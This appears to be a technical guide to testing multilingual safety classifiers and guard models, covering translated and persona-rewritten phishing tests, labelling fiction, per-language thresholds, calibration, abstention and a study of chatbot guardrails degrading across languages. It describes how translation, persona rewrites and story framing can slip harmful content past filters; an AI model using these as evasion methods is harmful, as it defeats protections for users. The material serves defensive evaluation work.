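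Adaptation, also called transcreation, keeps the purpose of a message but moves the scenario to the reader's country. Lee and colleagues had native Korean speakers find the American references in each request, translate the text, replace the references with Korean equivalents, and translate the result back into English as a check. Reviewers then looked for unnatural Korean, poor substitutes and changes in intent. Contributors couldn't use AI tools to write or evaluate the prompts, which makes the process slow and expensive.

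It also creates a new problem for a classifier test. An American bank's name may appear thousands of times in a filter's training data and its Korean substitute not at all, so a change in the score could come from the name rather than the language. The full solution is to make all four versions, as Lee and colleagues did. An easier one is to choose messages without local references, which made up 565 of their 1,235 tasks.

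Native messages are the closest match to what a classifier will receive in use. For the Aya red-teaming dataset, which *XL-SafetyBench* describes, people wrote harmful prompts directly in eight languages and marked each as a global or a local harm. These prompts can't go into the six versions without translation, but they make a good second test. If a filter catches 84% of the translated phishing and only 65% of the native phishing, the translated test was probably too easy, or the native scams are a kind that is harder to catch. Either way, the 65% figure better predicts how the filter will perform in that country.

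*LinguaSafe* (2025) combines all three sources in one benchmark of 45,000 entries in 12 languages, including Hungarian and Malay. PolyGuardPrompts, a benchmark for guard models, mixes naturally occurring conversations with human-verified machine translations. Combining sources gives better coverage, but the results for each source need to stay separate. A single score for each language would again mix the effect of the language with the effect of the source, especially if some languages had more native entries than others.

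### Adding code-switching

Many people mix languages in ordinary messages, and a test that leaves out this code-switching will miss part of their traffic. But if code-switching is one of a persona's habits, language and voice change together, and the test can't separate their effects. Doan and colleagues' personas each have a set frequency of code-switching, and the program that creates them has an option to turn it off. The six main versions should use personas without it.

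The tester can then add mixed-language versions of the neutral and persona rewrites, bringing each pair from twelve texts to sixteen. Bilingual speakers should write these versions, or at least correct them, because automatic methods such as Tan and Joty's produce sentences that few people would write. People who mix languages often follow a pattern. In one of Doan and colleagues' examples, a Vietnamese machine programmer keeps English words for the equipment, such as "conveyor belt".

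Texts in a different script also need their own group. *Minionese*, a benchmark for chatbots, reports different patterns of failure for standard translation, code-switching and transliteration (writing a language in another script), which a single "non-English" group would hide.

### Writing the persona variants

Doan and colleagues built their system to produce training conversations for chatbots, but it is also the most detailed published guide to writing persona variants. Each of their 743,010 invented people has a background (such as age, job and country) and a writing style, which is a list of settings for things like punctuation, emoji, abbreviations and typing errors. A language model rewrites an existing message in that style, with instructions to keep the request exactly the same and add nothing from the person's background. The software hides links, numbers and quoted text during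 the rewrite and restores them afterwards, which would also keep the link and the amount in a phishing message unchanged.

Rewriting from the list of settings worked better than rewriting from a one- or two-sentence description of the style. A language model judge preferred the list-based rewrite in 60% of pairs and the other in 33%, and both methods preserved the request in 92% of rewrites. The bigger advantage for testers is that they can change one setting at a time, such as punctuation or formality. Claims about identity, such as "I'm the school nurse", should be a separate variant because they add a fact to the message as well as changing its voice.

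The neutral rewrite should use the same model and the same instructions with the persona removed. Doan and colleagues trained a version of the encoder XLM-RoBERTa to tell real users' messages from rewrites of them. The classifier was right 84.6% of the time for persona rewrites and 75.9% for plain paraphrases, where guessing would give 50%. Rewriting leaves strong traces even without a persona, so a phishing filter could react to those traces instead of the persona. Length needs matching too, because in their data, personas who write long messages made the texts 1.56 times as long, while those who write short ones left the length unchanged.

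A harder problem is that the rewrites express the personas more strongly in some languages than in others. The table shows the share of rewrites that kept the request and adopted the persona's style, for each of the two rewriting models.

| Language | Gemma-4-31B | Ministral-3-14B |
|---|---|---|
| English | 75.1% | 67.6% |
| Spanish | 73.3% | 60.6% |
| Russian | 59.6% | 45.0% |
| Vietnamese | 59.6% | 31.7% |
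| Chinese | 57.6% | 40.8% |
| Arabic | 48.2% | 28.8% |

Doan and colleagues name Arabic, Vietnamese and Russian as the languages with the weakest style adoption, though Chinese scores about as low on this combined measure. Weak style adoption would make a classifier test understate the effect of voice. If a persona lowers detection by 14 points when a rewrite adopts it, but only half of the Arabic rewrites do, the test will show a drop of about 7 points. The tester could wrongly conclude that the filter handles unusual voices well in Arabic.

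Some styles don't exist in every language. Typing everything in lowercase can mark a persona in Russian or Vietnamese, but not in Arabic or Chinese, which have no capital letters. For each language, a native speaker should decide how a hurried teenager or a formal official would write, and then confirm that other readers recognise the voice.

A model can produce a persona rewrite in another language by translating and changing the style in a single step, or by translating first and changing the style afterwards. Doan and colleagues compared the two methods on 300 conversations. Translating first preserved the original request more often (99.0% against 96.0%) but adopted the persona's style slightly less often (58.2% against 61.1%). It also reached the intended language more often, though only in 88.6% of cases according to an automatic detector. Translating first is the better choice for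 this test set, with a check on the language of every text.

Models also tend to exaggerate personas. Two language models used as outside judges rated the persona rewrites as natural 7 to 12 percentage points less often than rewrites without a persona. Telling the model to use at most two chat markers, such as a greeting, an emoji or slang, raised the share that one judge rated natural from about 83% to 88%, compared with 94% for real users' messages. This weakened the persona, but the tradeoff seems worthwhile because a filter's errors on caricatures are a poor guide to its errors on real people's messages.

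The test set needs several personas per language, because the detector's scores in the study of imitated authors varied so much from one author to another. Using several keeps one unusual voice from determining the result, and assigning them to messages at random keeps a voice from always appearing with the same topic.

### Checking that a rewrite keeps its purpose

Before any rewriting, the tester should write down what each message is meant to make the reader do. For the fake courier, this might be "pay a fee to someone pretending to deliver a parcel". A reviewer who hasn't seen the original or the classifier's verdict then reads each rewrite and states what the reader is being asked to do, and a second person compares the two statements.

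Doan and colleagues had a language model sort nearly 2.4 million rewrites with four labels:

| Label | Share of rewrites |
|---|---|
| Same request | 74.0% |
| Added content | 18.5% |
| Dropped content | 4.1% |
| Changed scope | 3.5% |

On a looser check, 97.2% of rewrites kept the main request, so most of the changes were additions around it. These additions can still strongly affect a classifier's output. In one example, a general question about when people need to make quick decisions became a list of asylum cases because the invented person worked on asylum policy. An added bank name or deadline could by itself change a phishing score.

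A yes-or-no check of whether a rewrite keeps the request would miss most of these problems. An earlier check of this kind, by the same model, passed 91.5% of the rewrites that the four labels later flagged. A semantic similarity score is no safer, since the one Roth and colleagues used accepted paraphrases that reversed the meaning.

People disagree about these labels as well. Two of the *PersonaFactory* researchers labelled 100 rewrites without knowing the persona or the model's label. On whether a rewrite made the same request, their agreement had a Cohen's kappa of 0.60. Kappa corrects for the agreement expected by chance. If $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the chance agreement,

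$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

The language model's labels agreed with one researcher's at a kappa of 0.60 and with the other's at only 0.41. If two reviewers each call 74% of rewrites the same request, they would agree on about 62% by chance, so a kappa of 0.60 means they agree on about 85%. The model was stricter in 8 of the 9 cases where the researchers agreed with each other but not with the model. The model can therefore help find suspicious rewrites, but people should make the final decision, with two reviewers reading every rewrite and a third settling disagreements.

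*MrGuard* (2025), a study of a multilingual guard model, used a scale that helps with borderline cases. A translation scores 0 if its safety label no longer holds, 1 if the label holds but the meaning has changed, and 2 if neither has changed. A text that scores 1 can still be useful in a general test of phishing detection, but the six-version comparison needs texts that score 2, because a change in meaning could also change the verdict.

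A few bad rewrites can create a large false effect. In the invented example, suppose that 8 of every 100 persona rewrites in the other language no longer ask for anything, and the filter correctly passes all 8. It then caught 70 of the 92 that were still phishing, or 76%. If the detection rate for the neutral versions of those 92 messages is still 84%, the persona effect falls from 14 points to 8, and the interaction falls from 10 points to 4. Mistranslation can create the same false effect. The harmless messages need checking for the opposite problem, such as a persona rewrite that turns a courier's reminder into a threat.

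### Labelling fiction and role-play

A persona rewrite that passes these checks can usually keep the original's label, but a role-play version needs to be labelled again. An insult may no longer target a real person when one character says it to another, but a method for committing fraud still works when a character explains it. Labellers therefore need to state which kind of harm they are judging.

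*Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation* (Zhang, Peng and Loftin, 2026) offers a useful way to build a test set that separates language from voice, by splitting moderation into three questions. Appearance concerns the wording, and a text fails if offensive or violent expressions are severe, repeated or dominant. Intention concerns whether the author personally endorses or encourages harm, so quotation and reporting pass. Demonstration concerns whether the text itself contains instructions or details that somebody could follow.

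None of the three definitions mentions fiction, but they extend to it fairly easily:

| Text | Appearance | Intention | Demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|
| A villain briefly threatens another character | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| A character delivers a long, obscene tirade | Unsafe | Safe | Safe |
| A made-up dialogue mocks a real classmate | Depends on the wording | Unsafe | Safe |
| A narrator explains a workable fraud in detail | Safe | Depends on the author's stance | Unsafe |

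The test label then depends on what the classifier is for. A filter for a children's website may need to flag the tirade, while a guard model for novelists probably shouldn't.

For guard models that screen requests, the labeller should also ask whether a full answer would contain usable instructions. Zhang and colleagues give the example of someone asking how to kill a person and get away with it, which is unsafe by intention but safe by demonstration, because the text contains no method. A request for the same information inside a story could be labelled safe on both counts. The question about the answer works equally well for the plain request and the story. The harmless partner should use the same kind of story, or the test can't show whether the guard model reacts to the harm or to the fiction.

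Zhang and colleagues checked their criteria with five annotators on 200 texts, many chosen because the criteria gave different answers. Pairs of annotators agreed on 70% of labels for appearance, 71% for intention and 83% for demonstration. Fiction could well be harder to label, since an author's attitude to a character is often unclear. The annotators could answer "uncertain". A test with role-play should keep that option and report those texts separately.

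Using a language model for this job would be risky. The four models in Zhang and colleagues' study often flagged mild, joking or quoted language as appearing unsafe, and a character's speech closely resembles quotation. The models also confused intention with demonstration. In real chatbot conversations where the two criteria called for different labels, they got both right only 6% to 17% of the time. These percentages are approximate because the reference labels came from another language model's ratings. However, a majority of human annotators agreed with those labels on 84% of texts for intention and 98% for demonstration.

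If the classifier works from a written policy, the labellers should follow the same text, even where it leaves something out. Wang and Song gave their models HateCheck's definition of hate speech, which lists protected groups but not immigrants. One model then missed more of the hateful sentences about immigrants, and its output gave the reason that immigrants weren't on the list. If labellers used a definition that included immigrants, a test would count those misses as classifier errors, even though the policy caused them.

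## Measuring errors and setting thresholds in each language

Once a classifier has scored every message in a test set, testers need to know its detection rate and false-positive rate in each language, and how both depend on the threshold. A single overall figure can hide poor performance in one language. Suppose a filter catches 95% of phishing emails in English but only 40% in Bangla, and one phishing email in twenty is in Bangla. Its overall detection rate is about 92%. Giving every language equal weight doesn't help much, since nine languages at 95% and one at 40% still average 89.5%.

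### Why a threshold can fail when the AUC is high

AUC depends only on the order of the scores. Suppose harmless English emails score between 0.05 and 0.30 and English phishing scores between 0.60 and 0.95, while in another language harmless emails score between 0.01 and 0.10 and phishing scores between 0.20 and 0.45. The AUC is 1 in each language, but a threshold of 0.5 catches all the English phishing and none of the phishing in the other language. Lowering the threshold to 0.15 catches all the phishing in both languages but also flags some harmless English emails.

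A real case comes from watermarking, which hides a statistical pattern in a language model's output for a detector to recognise later. In *Auditing Cross-Lingual Fairness in Language Model Watermarking*, Nemecek, Zafar and colleagues (2026) tested six watermarking methods on three language models in eleven languages. They set each threshold to flag 1% of texts without a watermark. With the Unigram method and Google's Gemma 3, the AUC averaged 0.986, but a single threshold for all the languages caught no watermarked texts in any language. Giving each language its own threshold raised the average detection rate to 79.9%.

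The shared threshold was too high because Gemma sometimes wrote in the wrong language, and those texts pushed up the top of the score range. Removing them lowered the shared threshold from 14.14 to 4.53 and raised detection to 98.7%. Cleaning the data worked better here than setting separate thresholds, though the 98.7% covers only texts in the right language.

AUC can also overstate the performance that any threshold could achieve. If the scores of harmful and harmless texts follow bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.986 allows a detection rate of about 78% at a false-positive rate of 1%. An AUC of 0.90, which still sounds good, allows only about 30% at the same false-positive rate.

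In the audit, detection was much worse when the researchers used chat versions of the models. Their results table suggests this was mainly because the scores of watermarked and ordinary texts overlapped too much for any threshold to work well at a 1% false-positive rate. Averaged over all 18 combinations of method and model, giving each language its own threshold raised detection only from 44% to 48%. The researchers describe the drop as mostly a calibration problem because the AUC stayed above 0.5 almost everywhere, but comparing detection at the shared threshold and at each language's own threshold is a better way to tell a misplaced threshold from overlapping scores than looking at the AUC alone.

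### Shared and per-language thresholds

Let $H_\ell$ be a set of harmless texts in language $\ell$, $S(x)$ the score of text $x$, and $\alpha$ the false-positive rate that the operator will accept. Nemecek and colleagues set the threshold for each language at

$$\tau_\ell(\alpha) = \text{Quantile}_{1-\alpha}\big(\{S(x) : x \in H_\ell\}\big)$$

With 500 harmless texts and an $\alpha$ of 1%, the threshold is the 495th lowest score, so five texts score above it. A shared threshold applies the same formula to the harmless texts from all languages combined.

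A threshold shared across languages limits the false-positive rate only for the pool as a whole. With eleven languages and 500 harmless texts in each, a 1% rate allows 55 false positives. If all 55 were in one language, that language's false-positive rate would be 11%.

Something similar seems to have happened with another watermarking method, XSIR, on the language model Qwen2.5. With the shared threshold, XSIR detected 82% of watermarked texts in Hindi and 17% in English. Separate thresholds lowered the Hindi rate to about 53% and raised the English rate to about 69%. Because detection fell in Hindi, Hindi's own threshold must be higher than the shared one, so the shared threshold was flagging more than 1% of ordinary Hindi texts. The detection rates alone would have made Hindi look like the best-served language.

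The main argument for per-language thresholds is that they give people about the same risk of a false alarm whatever language they write in. Setting them also requires only harmless texts, which are easier to find than phishing. But if 1% of a supposedly clean set is really phishing with very high scores, a threshold set for 1% false positives will end up above all the harmless emails, much as stray texts raised the threshold for Gemma.

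A shared threshold needs less data than separate thresholds and no software to identify the language. That software makes mistakes, and it is unclear which threshold should apply to a message that mixes languages. An attacker might also add a few sentences in whichever language has the most lenient threshold. Separate thresholds also suffer from small samples. Nemecek and colleagues required at least 200 harmless texts to set a threshold for a 1% false-positive rate, but with 200 texts the threshold depends on only the top two or three scores. The true false-positive rate could then be from about 0.3% to 3.6%, compared with about 0.4% to 2.3% for 500 texts.

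A sensible rule is to measure errors in every language at the shared threshold first, and to give a language its own threshold once there are enough texts in that language to show that it needs one.

### False alarms in translated phishing emails

The detection rate and the false-positive rate can change by very different amounts when the language changes. In *Phishing Email Detection Using Large Language Models*, Hasan, BusiReddyGari and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok-3 to label emails as phishing or safe, using their LLM-PEA test framework. Newer models have superseded all three, so the exact rates are weak evidence about current systems.

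The multilingual test used English emails translated into Bangla, Chinese and Hindi. After unusable ones were removed, 170 harmless emails and 9 phishing emails remained in each language. The table gives the number of harmless emails each model flagged, calculated from the published rates.

| Language | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4 | Grok-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 17 (10.0%) | 4 (2.4%) | 41 (24.1%) |
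| Bangla | 22 (12.9%) | 52 (30.6%) | 75 (44.1%) |
| Chinese | 24 (14.1%) | 29 (17.1%) | 76 (44.7%) |
| Hindi | 24 (14.1%) | 42 (24.7%) | 70 (41.2%) |

Claude Sonnet 4 had 4 false alarms in English and 52 in Bangla. It caught 8 of the 9 phishing emails in English and all 9 in Bangla. The test showed harm from false alarms but no sign that translation helps phishing get through. None of the three models caught fewer phishing emails in any translation than in English.

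Hasan and colleagues nevertheless call these multilingual attacks, and they cite attack success rates of 10–40% in their conclusion. In their attack tests, at most 12.7% of phishing emails got past a model. Only the false-positive rates, which measure how often harmless emails are flagged as phishing, reach 40%.

The false alarms are still serious. If 1% of 10,000 messages were phishing, Claude Sonnet 4's error rates would produce about 230 false alarms in English and about 3,000 in Bangla. Clumsy machine translation may account for part of the increase, since two of the study's three prompts told the model to treat poor grammar as a sign of phishing. The study doesn't state which prompt the multilingual test used.

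Accuracy would have been a poor summary of these results, because a filter that flags nothing would classify 170 of the 179 emails correctly, or 95.0%. That is a higher accuracy than eleven of the twelve combinations of model and language achieved, including every one outside English.

The study also includes a test within English, in which GPT-4o reworded 189 phishing emails in professional business language. Claude Sonnet 4 missed 24 of the rewritten emails, GPT-4o missed 8 and Grok-3 missed none. Grok-3's perfect result looks less impressive given its 24.1% false-positive rate in English, because a model that flags so many emails will also catch most rewrites. The test included no harmless emails, so it can't show how much of the difference between the models comes from how readily each one flags emails.

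### How many messages a useful test needs

Nine phishing emails are too few to show much about evasion, even with a perfect score. The 95% exact interval, also called the Clopper–Pearson interval, gives the range of true detection rates that fit a result reasonably well. Its lower end is the rate at which a result this good or better would happen only 2.5% of the time. For 9 catches out of 9, that means

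$$p^9 = 0.025, \qquad p = 0.025^{1/9} \approx 0.66$$

The interval is therefore about 66% to 100%. For the 8 out of 9 in English, it is about 52% to 99.7%. Claude Sonnet 4 could have been much better or much worse at catching phishing in Bangla than in English, and this test would probably not have shown it. The intervals for the false-positive rates are much narrower, about 0.6% to 6% in English and 24% to 38% in Bangla, so chance can't explain the difference between those rates.

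The same reasoning gives the number of phishing emails needed for a stronger claim. If the filter catches all $n$ of them, the lower end of the interval is $0.025^{1/n}$. Few filters catch everything, so testers more often need a rule for planning a margin of error $m$ around an expected rate $p$:

$$n \approx \frac{1.96^2 \, p(1-p)}{m^2}$$

| What the tester wants | Messages needed in each language |
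|---|---|
| No misses, and a lower end of at least 90% | 36 phishing |
| No misses, and a lower end of at least 95% | 72 phishing |
| Detection near 90%, within 5 points | 139 phishing |
| Detection near 90%, within 3 points | 385 phishing |
| Detection near 70%, within 5 points | 323 phishing |
| False positives near 1%, within half a point | 1,522 harmless |

The planning rule is approximate and works badly for small samples or rates close to 0% or 100%. The exact interval is better for reporting the final result.

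Hasan and colleagues kept phishing to about 5% of their test set to imitate real mail. At that share, getting 385 phishing emails would take 7,700 emails in each language. Testers don't need to imitate the real mix, because they can measure the two error rates on separate samples and combine them afterwards. If $\pi$ is the share of phishing in real mail, $D$ the detection rate and $F$ the false-positive rate, the share of flagged emails that really are phishing is

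$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi D}{\pi D + (1-\pi)F}$$

With 1% phishing, Claude Sonnet 4's rates give a precision of about 28% in English and 3% in Bangla.

Using the same messages in both languages makes a comparison more precise. Suppose a filter catches 90% of English phishing emails and 80% of their translations. Measuring the 10-point gap to within 5 points takes about 385 emails in each language if the two sets are unrelated. About 200 matched pairs are enough if the filter catches only the English version in 12% of pairs and only the translation in 2%.

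Several versions of one message aren't independent observations, though. A hundred phishing emails, each written in five voices, are closer to 100 observations than to 500, because an email that is easy to catch in one voice is usually easy to catch in another. Testers can account for this by resampling whole messages, with all their versions, when they compute a confidence interval. They also need wider intervals when they compare many languages with English. Testing 50 languages one at a time at the usual 5% level would produce two or three false differences on average, even if the classifier worked equally well in all of them.

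### When a classifier may leave the decision to a person

Many systems act on a verdict only when the classifier is confident. Sending the other cases to a person is called abstention. A phishing filter could block emails that score above 0.9, deliver those below 0.1 and hold the rest for review. Its coverage is the share of emails it handles without review.

*One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage* (Yao, Zhou and colleagues, October 2026) tested whether one confidence threshold works equally well across languages. The study took 1,000 requests to voice assistants, each in 51 languages, and had three commercial classifiers choose among 59 purposes, such as setting an alarm. It counted a request as covered, meaning handled automatically, if the top option had a probability of at least 0.9. The table's gap column shows how many percentage points higher coverage was in English than in the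 other language, averaged over the 50 other languages. It includes only requests that the classifier got right in both languages.

| Classifier | Coverage in English | In Swahili | In Javanese | Gap | Gap after translation into English |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-6-luna | 59% | 36% | 27% | 11.2 | 0.8 |
| Microsoft-Decision-1 | 75% | 41% | 47% | 11.7 | 1.0 |
| Perplexity Decider | 78% | 48% | 55% | 8.6 | 1.4 |

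OpenAI's gpt-6-luna left 73% of Javanese requests to a person, compared with 41% of English ones. Many users would have waited for someone to confirm an answer that was already correct. For 32% of all Swahili requests, the classifier chose the right option but wasn't confident enough to act, compared with 22% in English.

These requests were first written in English, which might have given English an advantage. But Yao and colleagues found an even larger gap, of 25.0 to 33.4 points, with requests that native speakers of 16 African languages wrote and people then translated into English.

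Even when the researchers set a separate threshold for each language, aiming for a 5% error rate among the requests handled automatically, coverage was 17.3 to 18.9 percentage points higher in English than the average for the other languages. Translating the requests into English first narrowed this gap to between 6.7 and 13.7 points. With translation, the gap nearly disappeared at a threshold of 0.9, but that result overstates the benefit because predictions made with equal confidence weren't equally accurate.

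Thresholds set this way also missed the 5% target on new requests about half of the time, as expected when a threshold only just meets the target on the data used to set it. A stricter method accepts a threshold only if there is good evidence that the true error rate is at most 5%. At 90% confidence, this requires at least 45 automatically handled requests with no errors, since $0.95^{45}$ is just under 0.1. With 300 labelled requests per language, the method found an acceptable threshold in 63% of trials for Microsoft's classifier, 55% for Perplexity's and 11% for gpt-6-luna.

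### Confidence that falls too little

*Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence* (Du, Nguyen and colleagues, November 2026) compared how much accuracy and confidence fall outside English. The study tested 25 open-weight models in 14 languages on 17 types of task, including spotting harmful requests and toxic text. On matched items, accuracy was on average 3.5 points lower than in English, while confidence was only 1.8 points lower. The models were therefore more overconfident outside English, in 301 of the 325 combinations of model and language.

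An operator who sets the threshold in English wouldn't notice that accepted answers are less accurate in other languages. Du and colleagues chose the threshold at which 95% of the accepted English answers were correct. At the same threshold, an average of 92.6% were correct in the other languages, with 90.6% in Swahili and 90.0% in Tamil. The error rate in Tamil was therefore twice as high as in English. Safety tasks had some of the worst mismatches between confidence and accuracy. In Swahili, the difference grew by 11.6 points on these tasks.

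The two studies mostly measured different parts of the same problem, although one found too little confidence outside English and the other too much. In both, the models were less confident outside English, so fewer answers passed the threshold, and the answers that did pass were wrong more often in some languages. With Perplexity's classifier, for example, 3.6% of the automatically handled English requests were wrong, compared with 8.2% in Albanian. People who write in such a language may both wait longer and get more mistakes.

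Du and colleagues also found that the usual way of building multilingual tests can hide the problem. Accuracy fell by 4.1 points on human translations but only 0.6 points on translations they made with a language model. When tested on both versions of the same items, the models scored higher on the language model's translations in all 23 pairs of benchmark and language, though only 12 of the differences were statistically significant.

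### What recalibration can change

A classifier is well calibrated if, of the texts it labels with 80% confidence, about 80% have the right label. The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). The tester sorts the texts into groups by confidence, takes the difference between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages these differences:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\big|$$

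Here $n_b$ is the number of texts in group $b$ and $N$ is the total. A threshold can treat languages unequally even when ECE is low. A classifier that is right 60% of the time and always outputs 60% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence never reaches a threshold of 0.9. For gpt-6-luna, Yao and colleagues found that ECE in every language was within 1.8 points of the English value, while coverage differed by up to 32 points.

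Temperature scaling, a common fix for poor calibration, divides $z$ by a constant $T$ before turning it into a score. Du and colleagues fitted a separate $T$ for each language on 500 labelled items, which lowered the average ECE from 4.1% to 2.9%. A $T$ fitted on English lowered the average only to 3.8% and made calibration much worse for the two models built on Qwen3.5.

Temperature scaling makes a classifier's reported confidence match its accuracy more closely, but it doesn't make the classifier better at separating the classes. In a two-class filter, dividing the logits by $T$ never changes the order of the scores, so the AUC and all verdicts at a threshold of 0.5 stay the same. At any other threshold, scaling has the same effect as moving the threshold.

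In the November study, setting a separate threshold for each language with 500 labelled items per language brought the accuracy of accepted answers back to 94.9%, and 200 items worked nearly as well. But far fewer answers met these thresholds, 73% on average and 60% in Tamil, compared with 85% in English. The models' confidence was a weaker guide to which answers were right outside English, so reaching the same accuracy required sending more answers to people.

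### Who bears the cost of abstention

Users of a language with low coverage get more delays if the filter holds uncertain mail for review, and more phishing if it delivers that mail straight away. Testers therefore need to report how many messages the filter leaves undecided and what happens to them.

Abstention can also protect some groups less than others, because it removes only the mistakes a classifier is uncertain about. *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention* (Surana, 2026) shows this with an English toxicity classifier. The study groups comments by the identities they mention, so it is only an analogy for languages. Leaving out the least confident 30% of verdicts cut the overall error rate from 5.35% to 0.75%. The error rate for comments mentioning white people was 19.9 percentage points higher than for comments mentioning no group before abstention,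 and still 11.4 points higher afterwards. The classifier had made many of the remaining mistakes with high confidence.

The overall ECE was low, at 0.013, but calibration was worse for every identity group that Surana measured. Separate thresholds hardly helped. They reduced the error gap for comments about white people, but only to 19.7 points, and widened the gap for comments about Muslims from 9.3 to 11.2 points. The same could happen with languages if most of a classifier's errors in one language are confident ones.

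### A minimum report for each language

Readers can judge a multilingual test only if its report includes the figures below for every language, and for every voice if the test includes rewrites. The last column shows these figures for Claude Sonnet 4 in Bangla, based on the results of Hasan and colleagues.

| What to report | Why it matters | Claude Sonnet 4 in Bangla |
|---|---|---|
| Number of harmful and harmless messages | Limits how precise the rates can be | 9 and 170 |
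| Source of the messages | Machine translation can make a test too easy or too odd | Machine-translated from English |
| Classifier version and any prompt | Either can change the results | Version given, prompt not stated |
| Threshold and how the tester set it | Fixes the balance between misses and false alarms | None, because the model gave only labels |
| Detection rate with 95% interval | Measures missed harm | 100% (66–100%) |
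| False-positive rate with 95% interval | Measures harm to ordinary senders | 30.6% (24–38%) |
| Change from English on the same messages | Separates language from content | 1 more catch, 48 more false alarms |
| AUC, and detection at the language's own threshold | Shows whether moving the threshold would help | Needs scores |
| Average confidence and accuracy | Shows overconfidence | Needs scores |
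| Share left to a person, and the error rate among the rest | Shows who waits and who gets wrong verdicts | No option to abstain |

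## Finding the cause of a gap between languages

Suppose a filter catches 92% of phishing emails in English and 78% in Swahili. The filter may handle Swahili badly, or the gap may come from the texts or the grading. The table lists five possible causes. The judge is the person or program that decides whether each response was right, and in many tests it is a language model.

| Cause | Sign in the results | Check |
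|---|---|---|
| The model is weak in the language | Other models do well on the same texts | Run several other models |
| The language is hard for every model | All models do worse on most texts | Run several other models |
| A translation is faulty | Most models fail on a few particular texts | Have a native speaker correct them, then rerun |
| An item doesn't fit the culture | The same, though the translation is accurate | Have a native writer adapt the scenario, then rerun |
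| The judge is unreliable | The gap changes when people do the grading | Have people regrade a sample in each language |

Several causes can operate at once, and an average score combines their effects. Poor vector alignment is one reason for the weakness in the first row. A difference in class balance can distort a comparison even if none of the five causes applies.

### Item response theory

School exams raise the same problem, since a student who gets 60% on a hard exam may know more than one who gets 70% on an easy exam. Item response theory, a method from educational and psychological testing, deals with this by estimating the students' abilities and the questions' difficulties together, based on which questions each student got right. *Item Response Theory based Ensemble in Machine Learning* (2019) applies the method to classifiers, treating each classifier as a test-taker and each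 data point, such as a text, as a question, or item.

In the simplest version, a test-taker with ability $\theta$ gets an item of difficulty $\beta$ right with probability

$$P = \sigma(\theta - \beta)$$

The function $\sigma$ turns a phishing filter's $z$ into a score. The chance is 50% if ability equals difficulty, 73% if ability is one point higher and 88% if it is two points higher.

Some items separate strong test-takers from weak ones better than others, so the two-parameter version gives each item a discrimination parameter $\alpha$, with $P = \sigma(\alpha(\theta - \beta))$. If ability rises from half a point below the difficulty to half a point above it, the chance of success goes from 38% to 62% when $\alpha$ is 1, and from 18% to 82% when $\alpha$ is 3. Other versions add a guessing parameter for items that a weak test-taker can get right anyway. *Enhancing Classifier Evaluation*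 (2025) suggests that for classifiers the guessing parameter could point to shortcuts.

Software estimates the abilities and difficulties that make the observed right and wrong answers most likely. This likelihood depends only on the differences between ability and difficulty, so adding one point to every ability and every difficulty would not change it. The researcher therefore has to set the zero of the scale by convention, which is harder when the data include several languages.

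### The Stanford model, term by term

In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, a study from Stanford University, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) extended the two-parameter version to several languages. The test-takers are chatbots, the items are harmful requests, and success means a safe response, usually a refusal. For chatbot $j$, request $i$ and language $L$, the model is

$$P(\text{safe}) = \sigma\big(\alpha_i\,[(\theta_j + \delta_{jL}) - (\beta_i + \gamma_L + \tau_{iL})]\big)$$

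The table explains each term and gives invented values for one chatbot and one request in Swahili.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| $\alpha_i$ | How sharply the request separates safer chatbots from less safe ones | 1 |
| $\theta_j$ | The chatbot's general ability to respond safely | 0.92 |
| $\delta_{jL}$ | How much that ability differs in this language | 0 |
| $\beta_i$ | The hardness of the request in English | −2 |
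| $\gamma_L$ | The difficulty of the language for all chatbots and requests | 0.3 |
| $\tau_{iL}$ | The extra difficulty of this request in this language | 0, then 1.5 |

In English, $\delta$, $\gamma$ and $\tau$ are all zero by definition, so the chance of a safe response is $\sigma(0.92 + 2)$, or 95%. In Swahili, the language difficulty lowers it slightly:

$$\sigma\big(0.92 - (-2 + 0.3)\big) = \sigma(2.62) \approx 93\%$$

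If this request also has an item-specific gap of 1.5, the chance falls to $\sigma(1.12)$, or 75%. Most of the drop then comes from the gap specific to this request, and retraining the chatbot on Swahili in general might do little to fix it.

The terms don't match the five causes one for one. A faulty translation and a cultural mismatch both affect $\tau$, so the model can be used to find which items to inspect but not what is wrong with them. The model also has no term for judge error. A judge that is too lenient throughout a language makes that language look easier than it is, and one that misclassifies responses to a single request gives that request a false $\tau$.

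The data also can't fully separate a language being hard from all the chatbots being weak in it. Lowering every chatbot's $\delta$ in Swahili by 0.3 would have the same effect on the predicted responses as raising $\gamma$ by 0.3. So $\delta$ is best read as a comparison with the other chatbots in the test.

The same problem affects $\gamma$ and $\tau$, because a rise in $\gamma$ can cancel a fall in every $\tau$. Zhang and colleagues dealt with it by choosing 40 anchor requests whose behaviour seemed to change least between languages and holding their $\tau$ close to zero. They also assumed that most other item-specific gaps are small. In simulations built to resemble their data, 9% of the chosen anchors were wrong when a quarter of all requests had gaps, and 27% were wrong when half did. When half had gaps and every gap made the request harder, 60% of the anchors were wrong, which is worse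 than picking at random.

Using English as the reference also affects which items show the largest gaps. When the researchers refitted the model with each of the other languages as the reference, two versions shared on average about 55 of their 100 largest gaps. That is far more than chance would give, but a tester who wants a list of faulty items should check whether each item stays on the list when the reference changes.

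### Why some chatbots did worst in English

Zhang and colleagues used MultiJail, a set of 315 requests in English and nine other languages, including Swahili, Javanese and Bengali. They tested 16 models from the GPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek families, each at up to four settings that control how random its output is, for a total of 61 configurations. They collected ten responses to each request in each language from every configuration, about 1.9 million in all, and used GPT-5.2 to grade them.

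The researchers expected the most failures in languages with little training data, based on earlier research. But 22 of the 61 configurations failed most often in English, a result they call the English reversal. These were all 16 Grok configurations, all 4 DeepSeek ones and 2 of the 5 Claude ones. With one configuration per model, 6 of 16 failed most often in English. Grok gave unsafe responses to 22.0% of the English requests, compared with 15.4% in Javanese, 14.7% in Swahili and 12.3% in Bengali.

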